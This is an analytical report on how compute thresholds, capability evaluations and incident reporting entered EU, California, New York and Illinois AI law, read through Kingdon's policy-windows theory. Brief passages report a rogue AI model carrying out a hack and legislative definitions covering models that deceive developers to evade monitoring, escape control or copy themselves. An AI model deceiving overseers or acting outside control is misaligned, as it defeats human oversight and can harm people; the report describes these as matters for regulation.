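# How technical AI safety ideas entered legislation through policy windows

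## The laws, the three ideas and the theory of policy windows

Technical AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how their developers can detect and prevent it. Until the early 2020s its results appeared mostly in papers and in the internal rules of a few companies. Between 2021 and 2026 legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois turned three of its ideas into legal duties: thresholds that single out the riskiest models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and reports of serious incidents. The US Congress debated the same ideas but did not pass a statute.

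The multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, is one of the most widely used explanations in political science of how specialists' ideas become law. Kingdon held that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that policy changes when someone brings them together during a policy window, a short period in which a proposal can reach the agenda or become law.

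Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products) has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and machine-learning researchers compare the scale of models by training compute, the number of these operations used in training. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the totals for notable models. A model above the threshold counts as having systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and its provider takes on extra duties. Training compute does not directly measure danger, and the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no such threshold. The figure also changed during the negotiations that followed. Someone had to bring this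 research statistic into the legal text while the text was still open to change.

### The three ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply or the law presumes a risk. Its appeal is practical. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, presents 10^25 as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission may amend it without reopening the Act. American texts mostly use 10^26, ten times as much, after the figure in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The factor of ten matters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of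 state, European and voluntary rules by a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI's count for May 2026: three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two lines. (CSIS expands FLOP as operations "per second", which is a slip. The laws count a total, and a rate would measure the speed of the hardware.)

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluations that entered legislation look for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with little human direction, or evading the developer's control. Testing protects people only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to the results, so developers write a safety framework, a plan for testing their models and for acting if a test shows danger. Lawmakers can require the evaluation or the framework. The AI Act requires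 providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which leaves the choice of tests largely to them. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has complied. An audit can confirm that a company followed its plan without showing much about whether the plan was good.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about serious harm or a near miss. Legislators have differed on what counts as an incident and how long the developer may wait to report it. According to CSIS, the European triggers are a death or serious harm to someone, grave and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a major breach of cybersecurity, serious damage to the environment or to property, and infringements of fundamental rights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S.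 House of Representatives, has a shorter list that is more specific to AI. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

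### The measures that recur

Eight texts come up repeatedly between 2023 and 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, in the first row, is a 2025 document that model providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Measure | Date and status | Compute threshold | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Provider must evaluate the model, in-house or outside | Yes; 2 to 15 days by severity under the Code of Practice |
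| US Executive Order 14110 | Order of October 2023; revocation in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers had to share safety-test results with the government | No |
| California SB 1047 | Veto, September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs | Safety protocol, testing and outside audits | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework; outside checks optional | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
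| New York RAISE Act | Law, December 2025 | As in SB 53 | Public safety framework; outside checks optional | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Law, July 2026; in effect from January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework and yearly independent audit, both from January 2028 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
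| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models | Safety framework and audits | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, July 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue and spending tests | Public safety framework and yearly independent audit | Yes |

"Frontier model" is the American term for the most capable models. Most of the entries for Europe, California and New York come from a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as the third state law of its kind and the first to require independent audits. The act's staggered starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

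The two federal texts closely resemble the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft on 4 June 2026 but did not formally introduce it then (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its frontier provisions closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also proposed a three-year preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte followed with the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by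 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

According to CSIS, the most burdensome versions of the state bills failed, while the versions that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Any theory has to account for this pattern.

### Where Kingdon's framework comes from

Kingdon studied the US federal government by interviewing more than 240 participants, most of them in health and transport policy, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. His theory started from a 1972 paper by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen on universities and other complex organisations. They compared decision-making in these organisations to a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions. Participants come and go, and the outcome depends on what is in the can when a decision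 is due. This differs from the textbook account, in which an organisation notices a problem, lists the options and picks one. Solutions often arrive before problems, because people believe in them or have jobs that depend on them. In a passage available in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon quotes the paper's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer".

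The garbage can model had four streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice. Kingdon kept the first two. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that Kingdon merged the other two into a single politics stream.

He also kept the model's assumptions about decision-makers, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) set out in *Travelling Far and Wide*. Most policy-makers do not know early on which policy they prefer, and they have almost no time to think any one issue through. They also face ambiguity, which, unlike uncertainty, more information does not reduce. For example, they can treat the release of a powerful AI model as a matter of consumer protection, national security or industrial competition. Further tests of the AI model will not settle which of these is right, so people who offer a way to frame the issue have room to influence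 policy.

### What moves each stream

The problem stream consists of conditions that people might come to see as needing action. People notice a condition through a worsening indicator, a focusing event (something sudden and visible, like an accident), or feedback from an existing programme. Even then, somebody has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem, and the literature calls this person a problem broker. The role matters for AI because much of the alleged danger lies in the future. Experts who warn of a risk without proposing a law are problem brokers.

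Focusing events do not open policy windows automatically, according to 1998 work by Thomas Birkland that Signé cites. Their effect depends largely on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. In July 2026, after a rogue AI model from OpenAI carried out a hack, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The basic remedy was not new. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but CSIS observed just before the hack that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had all dropped the idea. The hack attached an existing solution to a new problem, as in the garbage can model.

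In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, legislative staff, civil servants, academics and interest-group analysts work out proposals. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a primeval soup, which collide, combine and mostly disappear. Specialists circulate papers, testify, meet for lunch, float a bill, rewrite it after objections and float it again. He called this process "softening up", and it often takes years. Proposals that survive it tend to be technically feasible and affordable, to fit the specialists' values, and to have some prospect of a majority. A compute threshold fits these criteria well. Developers can calculate how much compute they use, a government can write the threshold in one line, and a high enough threshold exempts nearly every company, which helps with the majority.

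Softening up is so important because attention can arrive within days, while a workable proposal takes much longer to produce. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. So a group that starts drafting when the crisis comes has probably started too late.

The politics stream covers who holds office, what organised interests want, and the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it. A change in who holds office can quickly alter what is politically possible. For example, Executive Order 14110 lasted from October 2023 until President Trump took office in January 2025. Votes are a cruder sign of political conditions. MeriTalk reports that the Illinois law passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, which suggests that by 2026 the idea of such a law no longer divided the parties there.

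Mood is harder to determine. Signé describes a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff of whether attention to AI on social media shapes the agenda of Congress. Public attention led policy-makers' attention when the discussion was about AI's economic side, but not when it was about ethics. If safety is like ethics in this respect, which Schiff's result does not settle, a public campaign about catastrophic risk starts at a disadvantage compared with one about jobs.

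### Windows and coupling

A window can open in the problem stream, when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis draws attention, or in the politics stream, when the government changes or the national mood shifts. In the standard version of the theory, even an excellent proposal in the policy stream cannot open a window by itself. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new administration. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a digest for campaigners, windows close when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single proposal emerges.

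Coupling means joining the three streams while the window is open. The person who does this is a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted. Herweg and her co-authors distinguish policy entrepreneurs from political entrepreneurs, elected office-holders who take up the proposal and try to assemble a majority for it. One person can play both roles, but in AI policy a research group or advocacy organisation more often supplies a draft and a legislator takes it up. California's Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is one such legislator.

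### From the agenda to the statute book

Kingdon's book explains how issues reach the agenda but not why many of them then fail to become law. SB 1047, for example, reached the agenda and passed both houses of California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, proposed a second coupling to deal with this. Once an issue has won officials' attention at the agenda stage, a decision window opens, in which a political entrepreneur tries to assemble enough votes through package deals, concessions and some manipulation of how colleagues see the proposal. Formal institutions matter little at the agenda stage but a great deal in the decision window, when a governor can veto a bill or a committee chair can refuse to schedule a vote.

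Theorists disagree about what passes from one window to the next. In the 2015 model, it is a worked-out proposal. Signé reports a 2024 revision by Øvald, who argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that later bargaining determines the content. The AI cases are closer to Øvald's version. SB 53 had no duty to hire outside evaluators when it reached the legislature, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. Europe fits neither version neatly, because the rules on general-purpose models came up as a new issue while legislators were deciding on the rest of the AI Act, so in effect an agenda window opened during a decision window.

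Kingdon's framework needs further adjustment for the European Union, because its terms assume one national government and one electorate. In Brussels the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council (ministers of the member states) amend it, and the three settle the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. Ackrill, Kay and Zahariadis, in *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy*, reviewed the studies that had adapted the framework to this process and reconsidered what counts as a window or an entrepreneur there. Herweg, in a 2017 book on EU policy-making, defined European equivalents for each of Kingdon's concepts and distinguished agenda coupling from decision coupling. The adaptation remains unsettled. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, mention a review that found every study of the EU had defined the politics stream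 differently, making the studies hard to compare. For the AI Act, a workable definition of that stream includes the majority in Parliament, the positions of national governments in the Council, the Commission's priorities, and the balance of organised interests as those three institutions perceive it.

### Opened or exploited

While these laws were being made, experts answered consultations, testified, wrote commissioned reports and ran public campaigns, and they often claimed credit afterwards. These claims can be tested by asking whether the activity opened or exploited a policy window. An activity *opened* a window if the issue would not otherwise have reached the agenda at that time. It *exploited* a window if it changed the text once the issue was there. Some activities did neither. The agenda, in Kingdon's sense, is "the list of subjects that are getting attention" from people in government,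 and the usual signs that an issue is on it are a published draft, a scheduled hearing or a formal instruction to officials. A paper from years earlier that made specialists more receptive to an idea counts as having exploited a window only if somebody put its content into a draft after the window opened.

Kingdon thought that interest groups mostly block or adapt proposals already on the agenda and seldom set the agenda themselves, so Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis leave them out of their list of what opens a window. Signé's summary, however, allows that policy entrepreneurs can open one from within. On the stricter reading, the framework predicts that AI experts will almost always exploit windows that elections, product launches and accidents have opened. The most likely exception is an expert acting as a problem broker, who persuades officials that a condition they already know about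 is a problem.

Exploitation is the easier of the two to document. Legislatures keep dated drafts and amendments, so one can see the week a clause appeared and compare its wording with a submission or report from shortly before. Committee analyses, the memos that staff write for members before a vote, often name a bill's supporters and opponents and give reasons for a change. Participants' accounts fill in what happened between the documents, but participants have an interest in the story, so their accounts deserve less weight where the drafts contradict them.

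The outside-evaluator clause in SB 53 shows how much such evidence can establish. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and proposed third-party evaluation of models. The clause was added to SB 53 the next month. This order of events is consistent with exploitation, but the bill's author may have planned the change anyway. A committee analysis that credited the report would be much stronger evidence. The dates are more conclusive on the other half of the test. The report cannot have first put frontier models on California's agenda, because the governor commissioned it in response to a bill that had already passed.

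Showing that an activity opened a window requires a claim about what would have happened without it, and no document records that. The best substitutes are evidence that officials had no plans before the activity, statements from them at the time that name it as their reason, and the absence of a rival cause such as an accident or an election. It also helps to compare two legislatures that faced the same event when only one had an active expert campaign. Critics complain that the framework can explain any success after the fact, and Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis answer that researchers should also study windows that did not lead to policy change. Their model is Zahariadis's study of the privatisation of British Rail, which came in 1993, after four political windows and two problem windows had passed without it between 1974 and 1992.

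## Compute thresholds: from a research measure to a legal trigger

On 28 November 2023, the draft AI Act rules on general-purpose models set the threshold for the riskiest models at 10^26 operations. Eight days later, a new draft lowered it to 10^25, the figure that became law. The threshold determines which companies have the Act's heaviest duties, but researchers originally counted operations to compare training runs.

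### Counting the operations

Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations on many chips at once. The total is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they reach only a share of their rated speed, called utilisation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and trains a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and less than a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The same chips would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and would need about 289 days to reach the American one.

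*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, running at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The example leaves out utilisation for simplicity. At 40% utilisation, the figure falls to about 7.5 × 10^19, and a developer would need 10,000 of these chips for about thirteen weeks to reach the EU threshold.

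The harder question is which calculations to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then refine it by fine-tuning (further training on smaller, selected data) and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used in all these stages before deployment, as well as the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model). Other firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep updating the total.

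This position was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on the later stages staying small. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists advances in reinforcement learning among the developments that cast doubt on the European method before regulators had properly applied it.

### Why researchers chose compute

A compute figure is available before there is a model to test, and it roughly tracks the model's capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute a developer uses and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and that more people will probably use and rely on it, which makes any failure more serious.

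Compute is also an attractive measure because developers pay for it roughly in proportion to how much they use, so a high threshold leaves out small firms and universities without a special exemption. The threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will normally end up with a weaker model. A cloud provider or other outsider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

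Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold as an initial filter that triggers notification and testing, not as a measure of danger. They want the test results to determine which safeguards the developer needs. They accept that risk estimates or capability tests would be better proxies for danger, but both are hard to measure early. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the weakness of this approach, which is that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is itself a proxy for risk. A rule based on two layers of proxies can easily stop serving its purpose, especially once companies start designing models around the threshold.

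Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds after the American order and the European deal, and they could name only a handful of earlier papers that had proposed them. But the idea was already circulating. In October 2023, Bas (2023) used *RCG Position Paper* to ask the EU negotiators to define frontier models by compute, starting at 10^24 operations, a figure that only seven existing models exceeded. Bas worked for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a science-policy group concerned with catastrophic risk, and referred readers to a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues for a fuller definition. He also noted that the European Parliament's draft already told a future AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run". In Kingdon's terms, the softening up had begun before the window opened, although specialists had not yet settled on a figure.

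### From 10^26 to 10^25

Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first prominent compute threshold in an official text. It broadly described a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could pose serious risks to security or public health, and directed the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

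Four weeks later the same number appeared in Brussels, in a note from Spain's Council presidency to the member states' representatives. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) offered two numerical tests. The law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" above 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant effect on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A provider whose model met either test would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The match with the American figure suggests borrowing, but the Presidency gave no source.

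The negotiators' text of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and dropped business users as an automatic trigger. The November draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The December draft kept that duty only for models with systemic risk, which made the threshold more consequential. Because compute is predictable, the December draft could also add a requirement that providers notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they would meet it.

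It is unclear who argued for the tenfold cut. Neither draft explains it or names the institution that asked for it. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays the news site Euractiv's account of the deal, gives the figure without a reason. The December text marks its changes against a second "Commission compromise proposal", so Commission officials had written at least some of the intermediate versions, but the cut may not have been their idea. The experts' papers don't settle the question either. Bas had asked for an even lower number, while Google and a group at Stanford, in papers discussed below, did not want compute as the main test.

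The negotiators may have chosen the lower figure because the drafts defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, around twenty known models had passed 10^25 and none had passed 10^26. A presumption set at 10^26 would therefore have applied to none of the most advanced models. The negotiators may also have wanted to make up for the lost user test. Both explanations fit the drafts, but no document confirms either.

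### The American variations

California's SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure and added a performance test. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained above that threshold in 2024. The performance test was meant to keep the law current, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

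After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the clause and added a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this shifted the bill from guarding against missing capable models to guarding against covering cheap ones. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the compute figure, but changing the cost figure would have required a new statute.

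The cost test would probably have exempted some training runs above 10^26 operations before long. One of the chips in the example above, at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 takes some 69 million chip-hours. If the chips rented for less than about $1.44 an hour, that run would have cost under $100 million and the law would not have applied.

Governor Newsom made the threshold a central issue in his veto message, questioning whether the state should regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. SB 53 still kept the 10^26 threshold, but it replaced the cost test with a revenue test, which New York and Illinois later adopted. The revenue test spares small developers directly, which the researchers had hoped compute would do indirectly. It also lets a well-funded laboratory with little revenue avoid the main duties.

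South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, ties safety duties to cumulative training compute. It leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without amending the statute.

| Date | Text | Compute line | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Position paper by Bas | 10^24 (proposal) | Benchmarks alongside compute |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Holds until the Commerce Department sets its own conditions |
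| 28 November 2023 | Spanish Presidency's note | 10^26 | *Or* 10,000 business users in the EU |
| 6 December 2023 | EU compromise text | 10^25 | Business users become one criterion in an annex |
| May 2024 | SB 1047, Senate version | 10^26 | *Or* performance equal to a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| 2024 | SB 1047, final version | 10^26 | *And* more than $100 million in training costs |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | 10^26 | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
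| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Covers "frontier developers" | $500 million in revenue |

### Test results or market reach

Google criticized the European compute criterion before it included a numerical threshold. Its October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, responded to a plan to sort models into tiers by compute, training data and number of users. Negotiators were discussing compute no later than the month of the American order, so the order gave them at most a figure for the threshold.

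Google accepted that larger training runs had been associated with greater capability, but only when the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. In practice, developers change all three. The company cited small models such as Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size, and models trained on the outputs of larger ones. It also gave the example of two models trained with the same compute, one with careful data checks and continuous safety testing and the other with neither, which would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. The paper criticized thresholds based on user numbers too, because these numbers are known only after release and millions of people may use a model for trivial things, while a few users in critical sectors could do serious damage.

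Google wanted performance benchmarks and evaluations instead, and compared them to crash tests for cars. But Google itself called such tests "very nascent" and expected any thresholds based on them to need continual revision. It proposed leaving the details to voluntary codes and opposed mandatory external testing regardless of identified risk. If the negotiators had agreed, the law would have relied on tests that nobody had yet standardised and that the companies would largely have run themselves. Google had a commercial interest in that outcome, though this does not make its technical point about compute wrong.

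On 1 December 2023, Rishi Bommasani and four co-authors, writing for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), proposed the opposite correction, which was to put stricter duties on models with demonstrated impact on society. Possible measures of impact included the number of paying customers, applications built on a model, users of those applications and queries. The Act would state the principle, and the AI Office would choose the threshold and revise it quickly. If providers of high-risk systems had to declare which model they had built on, officials could trace a model's influence much as a citation database traces a scientific paper's.

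The argument for measuring impact is that governments regulate to protect people, and models affect people when they are used. But a regulator can count users only after release, and for some of the risks that worry safety researchers, such as help with a biological weapon, one user is enough to cause the harm. The Stanford group offered its plan as common ground between the negotiators and said it was not the group's ideal. The plan also allowed the Act to name other measures if nobody could find a workable measure of impact in time.

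Parts of both positions survive in Annex XIII of the Act, which lists seven criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model below the compute line. The draft of 6 December already had their substance:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, training time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
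- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes at 10,000 business users, and the number of registered end-users

The annex includes Google's preferred criterion in its fourth item and Stanford's in its last. Neither applies automatically, because the Commission has to decide to designate the model. The annex left out Stanford's count of high-risk systems built on a model, which would have come closest to measuring impact.

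Neither paper can be credited with these clauses. Google was already arguing against user counts in October, so the idea was under discussion well before the Stanford proposal, and the 10,000-user test appeared in the Presidency's note three days before the proposal. The Stanford group had also published an earlier post on how to set tiers. The November annex already listed performance benchmarks, which could reflect some influence from Google or the drafters' own thinking.

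### Where "systemic risk" came from

The AI Act took the term "systemic risk", its name for the dangerous tier, from finance. Hacker and colleagues trace the term's policy use to the 1990 Lamfalussy Report on the links between banks' payment systems. In finance, it describes a failure that spreads, as when one bank collapses, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and the losses pass along the chain until the whole system is in danger. After the 2008 crisis, EU law defined it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy.

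The Digital Services Act of 2022 carried the term "systemic risk" over to online platforms. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and victims of gender-based violence. The Act gives no single definition of the term, which still involves something spreading. Here content spreads, and the user threshold measures a platform's reach.

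The meaning of "systemic risk" changed again in the AI Act. The term had described the connections between institutions, but the Act used it for a property of the strongest models. In every version, the risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Presidency's November draft covered such risks if they could seriously harm products, capital, services and society, including national security. The December draft required a significant effect on the internal market due to reach *and* negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The final Article 3(65) changed that "and" to "or", so a model may qualify through its dangerous effects even if few people use it.

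Safety researchers' concerns entered through the explanatory text. A draft recital from December lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves, and attributes this list to "international approaches". It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to democratic values. The balance had shifted by the 2025 Code of Practice, which singles out four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The four do not include discrimination, which the Digital Services Act would cover under fundamental rights.

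Hacker and colleagues object that the Act confuses which developers to regulate with which models pose systemic risk. Older and weaker models can do widespread harm too, as image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people have shown. Because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, a model can also stop being systemically risky when a rival releases a better one, even though nothing about its own use has changed. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to burden only the largest developers, such as clarity or sparing small firms. But they argue that the Act should then describe the threshold as a choice about whom to regulate and keep it separate from the definition of the risk. This seems right, and it would also make the number easier to defend, because lawmakers could admit that a practical cut-off is somewhat arbitrary instead of having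 to show that danger begins at 10^25 operations.

### How the thresholds have aged

A fixed number can fail by catching too many models or by missing dangerous ones. Compute thresholds have begun to do both.

When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest models go from 10^25 to 10^26 in less than two years, and other developers follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. If so, a tier meant for a few exceptional models would cover a large part of the industry.

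Current counts are less certain than that forecast suggests. CSIS's tally for May 2026, based on Epoch AI data, implies that about eighteen models exceed the EU threshold. Yet Pistillo and Villalobos, also using Epoch's data, counted around twenty at the end of 2024. A cumulative count cannot fall, so the two must include different things. Both also rely on outside estimates of training compute, because most developers keep those figures secret.

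A compute threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing capable models. Pistillo and Villalobos examine ways developers can gain capability without a matching increase in training compute. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of its ability with a fraction of the compute. A developer can also enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one, fine-tune it heavily, or let the finished model spend more computation on each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do all of these things, so a model can end up below the threshold even if no one tried to evade the law.

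They suggest that regulators correct the count by allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a model has learned from another. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 operations to train could then count as 2 × 10^25 and fall within the European rules. They would also include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. On this point they are closer to Heim and Koessler than they first appear, since 15% is just above the largest ordinary case that the earlier paper reported. However, compute was attractive because anyone with the logs could add it up, and a multiplier for distillation brings back the expert judgement that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

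On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is the strongest evidence that the American threshold misses capable models. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which the company's chief science officer published data on its training progress. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, and that a rule based only on 10^26 operations may overlook strong models. He added that relying on that threshold alone had left the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the regulators' reach.

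There were earlier signs of this news. In March 2025, the blogger Simon Willison reproduced a statement about Claude Sonnet 3.7 that Anthropic had sent to the academic Ethan Mollick. Anthropic said the model used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Some of its later models evidently were not much bigger. Google's 2023 warning that developers would get better performance from fewer operations has held up well.

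Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 operations as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish conceded that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal is more credible because it runs against the company's immediate interest. However, the efficiency claim also promotes the company, and outsiders cannot check it because rivals keep their compute totals secret.

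Lowering the American threshold to match Europe's would do nothing about the growing number of models above 10^25. Heim and Koessler had foreseen the dilemma. A threshold may need to fall as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, but it may also need to rise as cheaper hardware brings smaller firms above it, or if evidence suggests that models of a certain size are harmless. Since one number cannot do both, defenders of compute thresholds have increasingly relied on a second trigger.

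Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also had a capability clause, which might have covered the sort of model that Anthropic described in 2026. The clause would have been awkward to apply, though, because it compared new models with those trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and there seem to have been no such models that year.

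The Commission can also change the threshold. The Presidency's draft would have had it do so through implementing acts, which give member states more say, but the December text switched to delegated acts. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", which by Heim and Koessler's reasoning would move the threshold in opposite directions. Hacker and colleagues report that the figure is already under scrutiny for revision. In the American states, changing the 10^26 threshold requires new legislation unless the statute gives the task to an agency, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that legislatures amend laws more slowly than agencies revise rules.

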